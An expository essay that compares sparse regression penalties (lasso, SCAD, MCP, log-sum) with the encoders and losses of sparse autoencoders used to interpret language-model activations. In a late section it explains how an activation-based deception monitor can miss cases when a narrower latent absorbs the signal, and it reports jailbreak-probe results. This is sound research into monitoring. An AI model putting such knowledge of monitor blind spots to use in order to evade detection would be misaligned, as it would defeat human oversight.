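# What nonconvex penalized regression can teach dictionary learning on neural activations

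## Sparse regression, sparse autoencoders and how they differ

In sparse regression, statisticians explain one quantity using a few variables chosen from many candidates. A geneticist might have readings for 20,000 genes in 200 patients and suspect that a dozen of the genes matter for some disease. The standard approach minimizes the usual measure of error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. With a suitable penalty, most coefficients come out exactly zero. The best-known choice is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For about 25 years statisticians have also studied concave penalties, whose slope falls as a coefficient grows in magnitude, and they have a fairly detailed account of when each kind of penalty selects the right variables.

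Dictionary learning is similar to sparse regression, except that the candidate variables must also be learned from the data. In 2023, researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside neural networks, began applying it to language models using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that reconstructs a language model's internal state from a few learned directions at a time. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person could name. Training an SAE requires some way to control sparsity, and the original method used an L1 penalty. The statistical results may therefore be useful for training SAEs, depending on how closely an SAE behaves like a regression.

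### The linear model and the lasso

The linear model is

y = Xβ + ε

where y holds n observations of the response, X is an n × p matrix with one column for each candidate variable, β holds the p coefficients, and ε is noise, which textbooks usually take to have mean zero and to be independent from one observation to the next. Least squares picks the β that minimizes ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of squared errors. If n is at least p and no column is a combination of the others, there is one answer, and it almost never contains a zero. If p exceeds n, as with the genes, infinitely many choices of β fit equally well and least squares gives no reason to prefer any of them.

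An analyst who believes that only k coefficients are nonzero can look for the best fit among all β with at most k nonzero entries. This is called L0 search, after the L0 count of nonzero coefficients. Once the support (the set of nonzero coefficients) is fixed, the rest is ordinary least squares, so the hard part is choosing the support. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 columns out of 100, and more than 10^145 ways to choose 50 out of 16,000, which is a modest dictionary size for an SAE. Good solvers rule out most subsets without checking each one and solve many medium-sized problems exactly, but the general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. An SAE would have to solve this problem for each of perhaps billions of tokens.

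The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced under that name in 1996, swaps the count for the sum of absolute values:

minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

The number λ sets how much fit the analyst will give up for sparsity. This objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global one and standard algorithms find it quickly. The exact zeros arise because the absolute value has a corner at zero. Moving a coefficient off zero immediately raises the penalty by λ per unit, so coefficient j stays at zero unless the inner product of column j with the current residual exceeds λ in absolute value. A squared penalty is flat at zero and has no such effect. However, the slope λ is the same for large coefficients, so the penalty pulls them toward zero too. This bias, which statisticians call shrinkage, was a main motive for concave penalties such as SCAD and MCP.

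### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, the model has a vector of d numbers for each token, called an activation, where d is often in the thousands. A layer's individual units, called neurons, can be hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

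One hypothesis is that the meaningful units are directions in the activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

in which h is the activation, each w is a fixed direction that belongs to one property of the text ("is written in French", "mentions a dog"), and each f says how strongly the property is present. These directions are the features. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features has to let some of them overlap. That is superposition. The price is interference: a readout along one direction also picks up whatever overlapping features happen to be present.

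Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand, in which two features, each present independently with probability q, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. (Taking the positive part, which neural network researchers call ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero.) This readout is right except when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability q². At q = 0.05 it recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, and the figure approaches 100% as the features get rarer. A linear readout recovers half, whatever q is. Sharing a dimension therefore loses little information when features are sparse, provided that the readout is nonlinear.

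According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions a single linear map needs to recover every combination of k active features grows nearly as k². Sparse optimization, which includes the lasso, can succeed with a number that grows as k times a logarithm. A sparse solver may therefore recover features from an activation with too few dimensions for the linear map.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that superposition explains unreadable neurons. He argues that the field misread its classic examples, including one that he and a colleague had found. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. If this holds up, it removes one motive for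 SAEs, but it does less to weaken the case that directions overlap. A layer of a language model commonly has several times more neurons than the vector it writes to has dimensions, so even fully interpretable neurons must write along overlapping directions.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation h and does two things with it:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It turns the d numbers of h into m numbers, with m usually much larger than d, and most of these should be zero. Each of the m hidden units is a latent, and the vector z is the token's code. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as an offset c plus a combination of the columns of the dictionary D, one column for each latent. In the basic version, training adjusts W, b, D and c together to make

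‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

small on average over a very large number of tokens. The codes are never negative, so the plain sum is the L1 penalty.

The columns of D have length one. Without some such constraint, the penalty could be made arbitrarily small by rescaling. For example, multiplying every column by ten and dividing every code by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth. Regression analysts put their columns on a common scale for a similar reason. Newer SAEs often replace the L1 penalty, for instance by keeping only the K largest latents for each token or by penalizing an approximation to the L0 count, but the encoder and decoder keep this general form.

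Researchers choose m, the number of latents. Shi and colleagues list dictionaries with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude latents ever became active. None of these figures is an estimate of how many features the model has. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, noted that many of its latents probably overlap and that having 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features. We therefore use "latent" for what belongs to the SAE and "feature" for what belongs to the language model. Whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question.

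When D and c are fixed, choosing the code that minimizes the loss for a single token is a lasso problem with nonnegative coefficients, up to a factor of two in λ.

| Sparse regression | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Design matrix X, n × p | Dictionary D, d × m |
| Response y | Activation h of one token, minus the offset c |
| Coefficients β | Code z |
| Support of β | Latents active on the token |
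| Number of observations n | Activation dimension d |
| Number of candidate variables p | Number of latents m |
| Noise ε | Residual h − ĥ |

Each token has its own code, so each token is a separate regression whose observations are the d coordinates of its activation. The sample size is therefore d, not the number of tokens. A training set of a billion tokens is a billion small regressions that share one design matrix, each with more candidate variables than observations.

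### Where the correspondence breaks

It breaks in four places, and each matters for a different group of theorems.

A regression analyst knows X from measurement, but an SAE's dictionary D is an estimate made from the same activations it is supposed to explain. Theorems about the lasso put conditions on the columns of X, such as low coherence (the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns). The coherence of D is just as easy to compute, but a low value would show only that the lasso can tell the columns of D apart. They might still not be the model's features, because a code can be exactly right for the wrong dictionary. The usual SAE scores cannot rule this out either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several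 common evaluations. A separate theory addresses when the data determine the dictionary at all.

Classical sparse coding solves a new lasso problem for every input, whereas an SAE computes the code in a single pass through a trained encoder (*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The SAE's approach is called amortized inference. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap, and notes that it vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

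If the columns of D were perpendicular to one another, a ReLU encoder could compute the best nonnegative code in one pass by taking the inner product of each column with the activation, subtracting a constant proportional to λ, and setting negative results to zero. When columns overlap, the right value for one latent depends on the others. Suppose two columns point in nearly the same direction and the first already accounts for the activation. The second latent should then be zero, even though its column has a large inner product with the activation. An iterative solver can reach this answer by subtracting what the first column explains and recomputing the second column's inner product with the remainder. The encoder has only one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, so it relies on weights that work reasonably well across all tokens.

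The practical effect of this is easiest to measure when the true codes are known. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with FISTA, a standard iterative solver for the lasso, while varying the number of observed dimensions relative to the number of latents. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, predicts that recovery should succeed once the number of dimensions passes a multiple of k·ln(m/k), where k of the m latents are active. FISTA began to succeed at a multiple of about 2. For 50 active latents out of 16,000, that is about 580 dimensions, well below the width of most language models, though the theory assumes suitably random columns, and a language model's features may not meet that assumption. Above the threshold, FISTA's codes correlated almost perfectly with the true ones, while the SAEs' correlations stayed between 0.2 and 0.5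 regardless of the number of dimensions.

A good part of the SAE's shortfall comes from its dictionary D, although the paper describes the encoder as the bottleneck. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap to a version of FISTA that also learned its dictionary. The two faults are presumably connected, since the dictionary was trained alongside a weak encoder and its columns came to suit that encoder. This is a problem for anyone who wants to borrow from regression, because a better solver applied after training would not correct the dictionary. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that poor inference and optimization might also explain why different SAEs do not always find the same features, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

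One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that the later layers of a language model also have to read these features, and they have no iterative solver. A code that only a solver can find might describe structure in the activation that the model itself cannot use. Shi and colleagues attribute this argument to the paper that introduced the Gated SAE, a variant that separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size. No one seems to have tested it directly. If the argument is right, exact recovery in the sense of regression theory is partly the wrong target.

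Many statistical guarantees describe how an estimate approaches the truth as the sample size n grows. Under the oracle property, for example, an estimator eventually does as well as it would if the support were known. For an SAE, n equals d, and the choice of model and layer fixes d. Ten times as many tokens means ten times as many regressions, each with the same number of observations as before. The extra tokens help estimate the dictionary, since all the regressions share it. In a billion tokens, a latent that is active on one in a million has about a thousand examples. But once the dictionary is good, more tokens don't improve the code of any particular token. Researchers with more data also tend to train wider dictionaries, which adds candidate variables to every regression without adding observations. Moving to larger language models could increase d, but it would also change the features.

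Finally, sparse regression and SAEs differ in their noise. In the textbook model, ε is measurement error or chance, and it has nothing to do with X. A language model that processes the same text twice produces the same activation, apart from rounding, so there is hardly any measurement error in an SAE's data. The SAE's residual consists of what the SAE missed. Some of it will be features that have no latent, and some will be encoder mistakes. Some may be structure that does not fit the format. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues in which days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. A single fixed direction with a strength attached cannot represent a circle, though the circles may themselves arise from simpler features squeezed together.

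There is direct evidence that the residual contains meaningful information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained linear probes (simple linear classifiers) to detect harmful intent in prompts to the model Gemma 2 9B. On kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, probes given only the SAE's reconstruction did clearly worse than probes given the original activation, so the reconstruction had lost information relevant to harm. Regression theorems that derive the right λ by treating the residual as independent noise with a known spread have no obvious counterpart for SAEs.

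A fifth difference is the sign of the codes. Regression coefficients can be positive or negative, but codes from a ReLU encoder cannot be negative, so a property with two opposite poles along one line needs two latents. The restriction can also make features easier to separate. In the example of h = f₁ − f₂, the two directions are exact opposites, with an absolute cosine similarity of 1, the worst coherence possible. If coefficients could take either sign, no method could tell a positive amount of the first feature from a negative amount of the second. With nonnegative values, the two are easy to separate as long as they rarely occur together. Theorems that allow either sign can therefore be too pessimistic about SAEs.

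### SAEs in late 2026

The laboratories that did most to scale up SAEs have since moved part of their effort elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had turned toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent. SAEs are one way to do that, but they now have competitors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.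 Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The company has not dropped SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

Google DeepMind's team changed course earlier, in 2025, when Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though they would still use them. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, described a general move from ambitious reverse engineering to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability.

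The harmful-intent experiment was part of the reason, and it illustrates what goes wrong when latents and features do not match. A linear probe on the raw activation was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues leave the cause open. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE is working as intended, or the feature may exist and the SAE failed to learn it. We cannot tell which explanation is right from this experiment because there is no list of true features to compare against.

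The difference is serious for a safety monitor. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that seems to represent deception and sets an alarm to go off when it activates. If a narrower latent activates in its place in some contexts, a known failure called absorption, the alarm won't go off in those contexts, and the auditor may take that as evidence that there is no deception. The difference matters less when researchers use an SAE only to generate hypotheses, because they can test a hypothesis on new data whether or not the latent matches anything in the model. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that most of the disappointing results come from tasks where the concept was known beforehand, and that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as what makes a headline attract clicks.

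Monitoring and reverse engineering require the right latents to be active on the right tokens. In regression terms, this is support recovery, and a low reconstruction error does not guarantee it. The lasso, too, can predict well from the wrong set of variables. Statisticians know a good deal about when regression methods predict well without recovering the support.

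## SCAD, MCP and log penalties and their thresholding rules

A sparsity penalty determines how strong the evidence for a coefficient must be before its estimate becomes nonzero, and how much that estimate is then shrunk toward zero. With the L1 penalty, λ controls both, so raising it to reduce false positives also increases shrinkage. Concave penalties loosen this connection. Their effect is easiest to see when the columns of X are orthonormal (of length one and perpendicular to one another), because the regression then splits into separate problems with one coefficient each.

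### One coefficient at a time

Let u be the coefficient that least squares gives to some column. With orthonormal columns, u is the inner product of that column with y. Penalized regression replaces it with the θ that solves

minimize ½(u − θ)² + p(|θ|)

where p is the penalty. The solution, viewed as a function of u, is the thresholding rule. The rules below treat positive and negative inputs alike, so we take u to be positive. At a nonzero solution the derivative of the objective is zero, which gives

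u = θ + p′(θ)

where p′ is the slope of the penalty. The estimate therefore falls short of u by exactly the slope at the estimate.

For the L1 penalty, the slope is λ everywhere. The resulting rule, soft thresholding, sets inputs up to λ to zero and shrinks larger inputs by λ. An L0 penalty adds a fixed λ to the objective for any nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. Keeping u unchanged adds λ and setting it to zero adds ½u², so the resulting rule, hard thresholding, keeps u if it exceeds √(2λ) and sets it to zero otherwise.

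### Fan and Li's three criteria

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and Its Oracle Properties*, proposed that a good penalty should have three properties. (They write "nonconcave" because they look at the penalty with its sign reversed.)

- Near-unbiasedness: large coefficients come back almost unchanged.
- Sparsity: small coefficients become exactly zero.
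- Continuity: a small change in the data produces only a small change in the estimate.

Each property corresponds to a condition on θ + p′(θ), the right-hand side of the equation above. A penalty is nearly unbiased if its slope is zero for all large θ. It gives sparse solutions if θ + p′(θ) has a positive minimum, because the equation has no nonzero solution when u is below that minimum. The thresholding rule is continuous if the minimum is at θ = 0. If the minimum is elsewhere, then for some inputs both zero and a clearly positive θ are local minima of the penalized objective, and the solution jumps from one to the other as u grows.

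The L1 penalty gives θ + λ, which is smallest at θ = 0, so soft thresholding is sparse and continuous. However, the penalty's slope never falls, so with λ = 1 a coefficient of 100 is shrunk to 99. Ridge regression uses the penalty λθ², whose slope of 2λθ vanishes at zero. Adding θ to this slope gives (1 + 2λ)θ, whose minimum value is zero, so ridge never sets a coefficient exactly to zero unless u is already zero. It also shrinks all coefficients, including large ones, by the same proportion.

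Hard thresholding keeps large coefficients unchanged and sets small ones to zero, but it is discontinuous. With an L0 penalty weight of 1, an input of 1.41 becomes 0 while an input of 1.42 stays at 1.42. Fan and Li were concerned that such jumps make a model's predictions unstable. Almost identical datasets could produce noticeably different models.

No convex penalty has all three properties. Sparsity and continuity together require a positive slope at zero, and exact unbiasedness requires the slope to reach zero at larger θ. The slope must therefore fall in between, which a convex function's slope never does. This is the basic argument for concave penalties, although concavity alone is not enough. The Lq penalties, λθ^q, are concave for q between 0 and 1, and their slope approaches zero as θ grows. But the slope is infinite at zero, so θ + p′(θ) has its minimum away from zero and the thresholding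 rule is discontinuous. With q = ½ and λ = 1, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the input passes 1.5. For q above 1, the rule is continuous but not sparse. Fan and Li point out that L1 is the only penalty in the family whose rule is both sparse and continuous.

### SCAD, MCP and the log penalty

The table gives the formulas for nonnegative θ and u. The constants satisfy a > 2, γ > 1 and δ > 0.

| Penalty | p(θ) | Slope p′(θ) | Output for input u |
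|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λθ | λ | 0 up to λ; then u − λ |
| L0 | 0 at θ = 0; otherwise λ | 0 for θ > 0 | 0 up to √(2λ); then u |
| SCAD | λθ up to λ; (2aλθ − θ² − λ²)/(2(a − 1)) up to aλ; then (a + 1)λ²/2 | λ up to λ; (aλ − θ)/(a − 1) up to aλ; then 0 | 0 up to λ; u − λ up to 2λ; ((a − 1)u − aλ)/(a − 2) up to aλ; then u |
| MCP | λθ − θ²/(2γ) up to γλ; then γλ²/2 | λ − θ/γ up to γλ; then 0 | 0 up to λ; γ(u − λ)/(γ − 1) up to γλ; then u |
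| Log | λ log(δ + θ) | λ/(δ + θ) | 0 up to a cutoff; then (u − δ)/2 + √((u + δ)²/4 − λ) |

Fan and Li designed SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) to meet all three criteria. The penalty's slope equals that of the lasso until θ reaches λ, then falls linearly to zero at aλ. SCAD therefore shrinks small coefficients as the lasso does but leaves large ones unchanged.

The usual value a = 3.7 comes from a calculation in the same paper. Fan and Li assumed that the true coefficients follow a normal distribution with variance aλ and computed the average squared error for different values of a. With fewer than 100 coefficients, the error was lowest near a = 3.7. The error was not very sensitive to a, even with 4,096 coefficients. The value is a reasonable default for regression, but the calculation is unrelated to the distribution of latent activations in an SAE.

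Zhang (2010) introduced MCP, the minimax concave penalty, in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*. Its slope starts to fall immediately and reaches zero at γλ. Zhang chose this shape because it is the least concave penalty that starts with slope λ and has no slope beyond γλ. Concavity here is the fastest rate at which the slope falls, which is 1/γ for MCP. The less concave the penalty, the easier it is for the convex squared error to keep the whole objective convex.

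Between λ and γλ, MCP's thresholding rule is a straight line that rises from 0 to γλ with slope γ/(γ − 1). Any other continuous rule with the same endpoints has to be steeper somewhere, and the steep parts of a rule magnify noise in u. If SCAD and MCP both stop shrinking at 3.7λ, SCAD's steepest slope is 1.59 and MCP's is 1.37. SCAD is steeper because it follows soft thresholding up to 2λ, which leaves a shorter interval in which to remove the shrinkage.

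Breheny and Huang (2011), in *Coordinate descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized regression*, note that MCP's thresholding rule approaches soft thresholding as the constant γ grows and hard thresholding with cutoff λ as γ approaches 1. They also identify it with "firm shrinkage", a rule that Gao and Bruce proposed in 1997. SCAD's rule also approaches soft thresholding as a grows, but it does not become hard thresholding as a approaches 2.

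The log penalty shrinks even large coefficients, because its slope λ/(δ + θ) decreases toward zero as θ grows but never reaches it. Prater-Bennette, Shen and Tripp (2021), in *The Proximity Operator of the Log-Sum Penalty*, proved the exact thresholding rule and showed that for a large input u, the output falls below u by about λ/(u + δ). Furuhashi, Kuroda and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties*, explain that the log penalty reduces the bias without eliminating it because it grows without limit, whereas MCP becomes constant and leaves large coefficients unbiased.

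The log penalty's rule is continuous if δ is at least √λ, with the output rising from zero once u passes λ/δ. If δ is smaller, the objective can have one local minimum at zero and another at a positive value, and the rule jumps where their objective values are equal. This cutoff lies between 2√λ − δ and λ/δ and has to be found numerically. In *Phase transition in compressed sensing using log-sum penalty and adaptive smoothing*, Morita, Ricci-Tersenghi and Ohzeki (2026) adjust δ as their algorithm runs to keep the rule continuous, because a jump can turn a small disturbance in one iteration into a large one in the next.

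The log penalty's advantage is that δ alone controls its shape. The penalty behaves like a rescaled L1 penalty when δ is very large and like a rescaled L0 penalty when δ is very small.

### The rules on three inputs

With λ = 1, the rules give these outputs for inputs of 1.5, 2.5 and 5:

| Penalty | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Output is zero up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| L0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.41 |
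| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 5 | 1 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 5 | 1 |
| Log, δ = 0.5 | 0 | 2.12 | 4.81 | 1.59 |

At an input of 5, SCAD, MCP and L0 all return 5, while L1 subtracts 1. The log penalty subtracts 0.19, and at an input of 50 it would subtract about 0.02. The concave penalties' outputs differ more at an input of 1.5, where SCAD gives the same result as L1 and the log penalty sets the coefficient to zero. The log penalty's output stays at zero until the input reaches about 1.59, then jumps to about 0.86. Choosing δ = 1 would remove the jump and barely change large coefficients, since an input of 5 would become 4.83 instead of 4.81.

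SCAD and MCP are unbiased only for inputs with magnitudes above aλ and γλ, respectively. In the table, MCP still shrinks an input of 2.5 by a tenth. If most of the true coefficients lie between λ and γλ, switching from L1 to MCP reduces the bias but does not remove it.

The same λ can be more severe under one penalty than under another. At λ = 1, the L0 penalty sets inputs of magnitude up to 1.41 to zero, and the log penalty in the table has a slope of 2 at zero, twice that of L1. When Fan and Li compared the expected errors of soft thresholding, hard thresholding and SCAD, they first tuned the three rules to give the same estimate at a coefficient of 3. SCAD then compared favorably with the other two.

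The appropriate value of λ also depends on the scale of the data. If all activations double in size, λ must double to keep the same solution under L1, SCAD or MCP. Under L0 it must quadruple, because the cutoff is √(2λ). Under the log penalty, λ must quadruple and δ must double. Activations may be much larger in one layer of a language model than in another, so a researcher who reuses settings across layers has to rescale them or normalize the activations first.

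### From a thresholding rule to an SAE encoder

SAEs apply similar rules to the output of a matrix multiplication. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that several standard SAE encoders have the form of a single step of a classical algorithm for sparse coding, the problem of finding the best sparse code z for an activation h when the dictionary D and offset c are fixed:

minimize ½‖h − c − Dz‖² + λR(z)

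Here R is the sparsity penalty. The proximal gradient method solves this by repeating two operations. It first moves z in the direction that most rapidly reduces the squared error, and then applies the thresholding rule for R to the result. If the method starts from z = 0 and takes a step of size one, the code after one round is

z = rule(Dᵀ(h − c))

so the input to the rule is the inner product of each dictionary column with the activation, after subtracting the offset. Zhu and colleagues then replace Dᵀ with a trainable matrix W and −Dᵀc with a trainable vector b. The result is an SAE encoder,

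z = rule(Wh + b)

and the thresholding rule has become the network's activation function. They work out this function for three penalties, each combined with the requirement that codes be nonnegative.

An L1 penalty gives max(u − λ, 0), which is a ReLU shifted by λ. An L0 penalty with weight λ gives JumpReLU, which returns zero below a threshold of √(2λ) and the unchanged input above it. Hard thresholding has the same threshold. If a limit of K nonzero entries replaces the penalty, the best choice is TopK, which keeps the K largest inputs. This is because dropping an input increases the loss by half its square. Any negative inputs among the K largest become zero, but this rarely matters because an SAE usually has far more than K positive inputs.

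These formulas assume a ½ in front of the squared error. SAE losses usually omit the ½, which makes the L1 shift λ/2 and the JumpReLU threshold √λ. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) omits it, so the soft-thresholding rule it derives for a decoder with orthonormal columns subtracts λ/2.

Zhu and colleagues also use the derivation to explain why JumpReLU and TopK SAEs perform better than ReLU SAEs. They match a standard ReLU with an L1 penalty whose weight is close to zero, and JumpReLU and TopK with non-negligible L0 penalties. This explanation does not seem right, because b is trainable and a ReLU with input Wh + b can reproduce a shifted ReLU for any λ by lowering b. A standard ReLU encoder is therefore compatible with either a strong or a weak L1 penalty. The remaining difference is that a shifted ReLU subtracts λ from every input it lets through,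 while JumpReLU and TopK leave those inputs unchanged.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that amortized inference has a long history in sparse coding. The derivation explains the encoder's form, but it gives little reason to expect accurate codes, because the columns of an SAE's dictionary overlap. The step size is also too large for the standard guarantee that each step improves the objective. That guarantee requires a step no larger than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is at least m/d for m unit-length columns in d dimensions. For an SAE with 16 times as many latents as dimensions, the step should be at most 1/16, but the derivation uses 1.

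Suppose the two nearly parallel columns from the earlier case have cosine similarity 0.9, and the activation is exactly 5 times the first column. The inputs to the thresholding rule are then 5 and 4.5. With λ = 1, soft thresholding returns 4 and 3.5, although the exact lasso solution is 4 and 0. Hard thresholding returns 5 and 4.5, which is worse because the reconstruction includes almost the same direction twice. A less biased rule does not correct for overlap between columns, and in a single step it can increase the error. The trainable W has to correct for the overlap by using encoder directions that differ from the dictionary columns.

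### AbsTopK and negative codes

Each of the three penalties above forbids negative codes, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a property with two opposite poles. Zhu and colleagues allow negative codes but still limit the code to K nonzero entries. The best code then keeps the K inputs with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. They call this SAE AbsTopK. In one of their tests, a single latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

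In experiments on four small language models, the largest of which was Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels. The experiments also tested steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its activations. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. A simple supervised method, which takes the difference between the average activations on two labeled sets of text, reached 80.6. At the other three layers tested, in Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B, the supervised method scored slightly higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench.

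The reconstruction result is less certain than the steering result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, and suggested differences in training as a possible reason. The original comparison also favored AbsTopK in two ways. First, a signed latent can replace two unsigned ones, so AbsTopK effectively had a dictionary twice as large, and a TopK SAE with twice as many latents would have been a fairer comparison. Second, Zhu and colleagues adjusted the JumpReLU threshold by hand to vary sparsity, whereas a JumpReLU SAE normally learns its thresholds.

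Signed codes also make latents harder to interpret. If two unrelated features point in nearly opposite directions, as superposition may well encourage, AbsTopK can assign both to one latent. Anyone who labels that latent using only examples where it is positive will miss the feature on the negative side.

### The activation function that MCP implies

Zhu and colleagues do not consider MCP, but the same step works for it. The derivation here is our own. For a nonnegative code θ and an input u, the problem is

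minimize ½(u − θ)² + λθ − θ²/(2γ) for θ between 0 and γλ

and beyond γλ the penalty is constant. Since γ is greater than 1, the objective is convex in θ and has one minimum. Within the range, setting the derivative to zero gives θ(1 − 1/γ) = u − λ. The solution is nonnegative only if u is at least λ, and it reaches γλ when u does. The activation function is therefore

- 0 for u up to λ
- γ(u − λ)/(γ − 1) for u between λ and γλ
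- u for u above γλ

It can also be written with two ReLUs:

z = [γ·ReLU(u − λ) − ReLU(u − γλ)]/(γ − 1)

With λ = 1 and γ = 3, the MCP rule maps an input of 2.5 to 2.25 and leaves an input of 5 unchanged, as in the table. The rule approximates the shifted ReLU when γ is large, and JumpReLU with threshold λ when γ is close to 1.

The MCP function has no jump, so its threshold λ can be trained with an ordinary gradient whenever an input falls between λ and γλ. JumpReLU gives no useful gradient for its threshold, because for almost every token a tiny change in the threshold doesn't change the output. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train JumpReLU SAEs with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient for the missing one. As γ approaches 1, the band between λ and γλ narrows and the MCP function's slope inside it grows, so fewer tokens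 contribute to the gradient and each contributes more. A researcher could start with a large γ and lower it during training. The MCP function doesn't correct for overlapping columns, though. In the example with a cosine similarity of 0.9, it returns 5 and 4.5, the same as hard thresholding.

SCAD gives a similar activation function with one more kink. The log penalty gives a curve that approaches the identity without reaching it and starts with a jump if δ is below √λ.

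### The penalty in the loss and the threshold in the encoder

In an iterative solver, the penalty determines the thresholding rule. In an SAE, a researcher can choose the activation function in the encoder and the sparsity penalty in the training loss independently. The activation function limits which codes the encoder can produce, and the loss determines which of those codes training favors. Zhu and colleagues mention that the λ in the encoder and the λ in the loss may differ in practice.

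Existing SAEs differ in how they combine a thresholding rule in the encoder with a penalty in the loss. The original design uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty. TopK limits the number of active latents in the encoder and needs no sparsity penalty. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes a JumpReLU SAE with a learned threshold in the encoder and a separate L0 penalty in the loss. If the decoder columns were orthonormal and the encoder used the same directions, the penalty's coefficient would determine the best threshold. When the columns overlap, the best threshold for a latent also depends on what the other latents already reconstruct.

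Changing the activation function but keeping the L1 penalty may leave the shrinkage in place. Suppose a feature always appears with strength 5, its column overlaps with no other, and the loss for its code z is ½(5 − z)² + z, where the second term is an L1 penalty with λ = 1. This loss is lowest at z = 4. A JumpReLU encoder subtracts nothing from its input, but training can still scale down the encoder weights until the input is 4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by training on L0 directly.

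Changing only the penalty has a different limitation. Suppose the loss uses MCP, which does not shrink large codes, but the encoder keeps its ReLU. The ReLU needs a shift of 1 to ignore inputs below 1, and it must then multiply the remainder by 1.25 to return 5 for an input of 5. An input of 2.5 then becomes 1.88, and an input of 10 becomes 11.25. A shifted straight line can be right at only one strength, so for features whose strength varies, a better penalty must be paired with an activation function that can take advantage of it.

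In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the activation function more directly. They took trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and replaced the activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all latents, with negative outputs set to zero. This adds only 20 parameters to an SAE. They then trained all the weights further, with a separate sparsity penalty that held L0 at its original level. Reconstruction improved for all three kinds of SAE, on activations from three language models.

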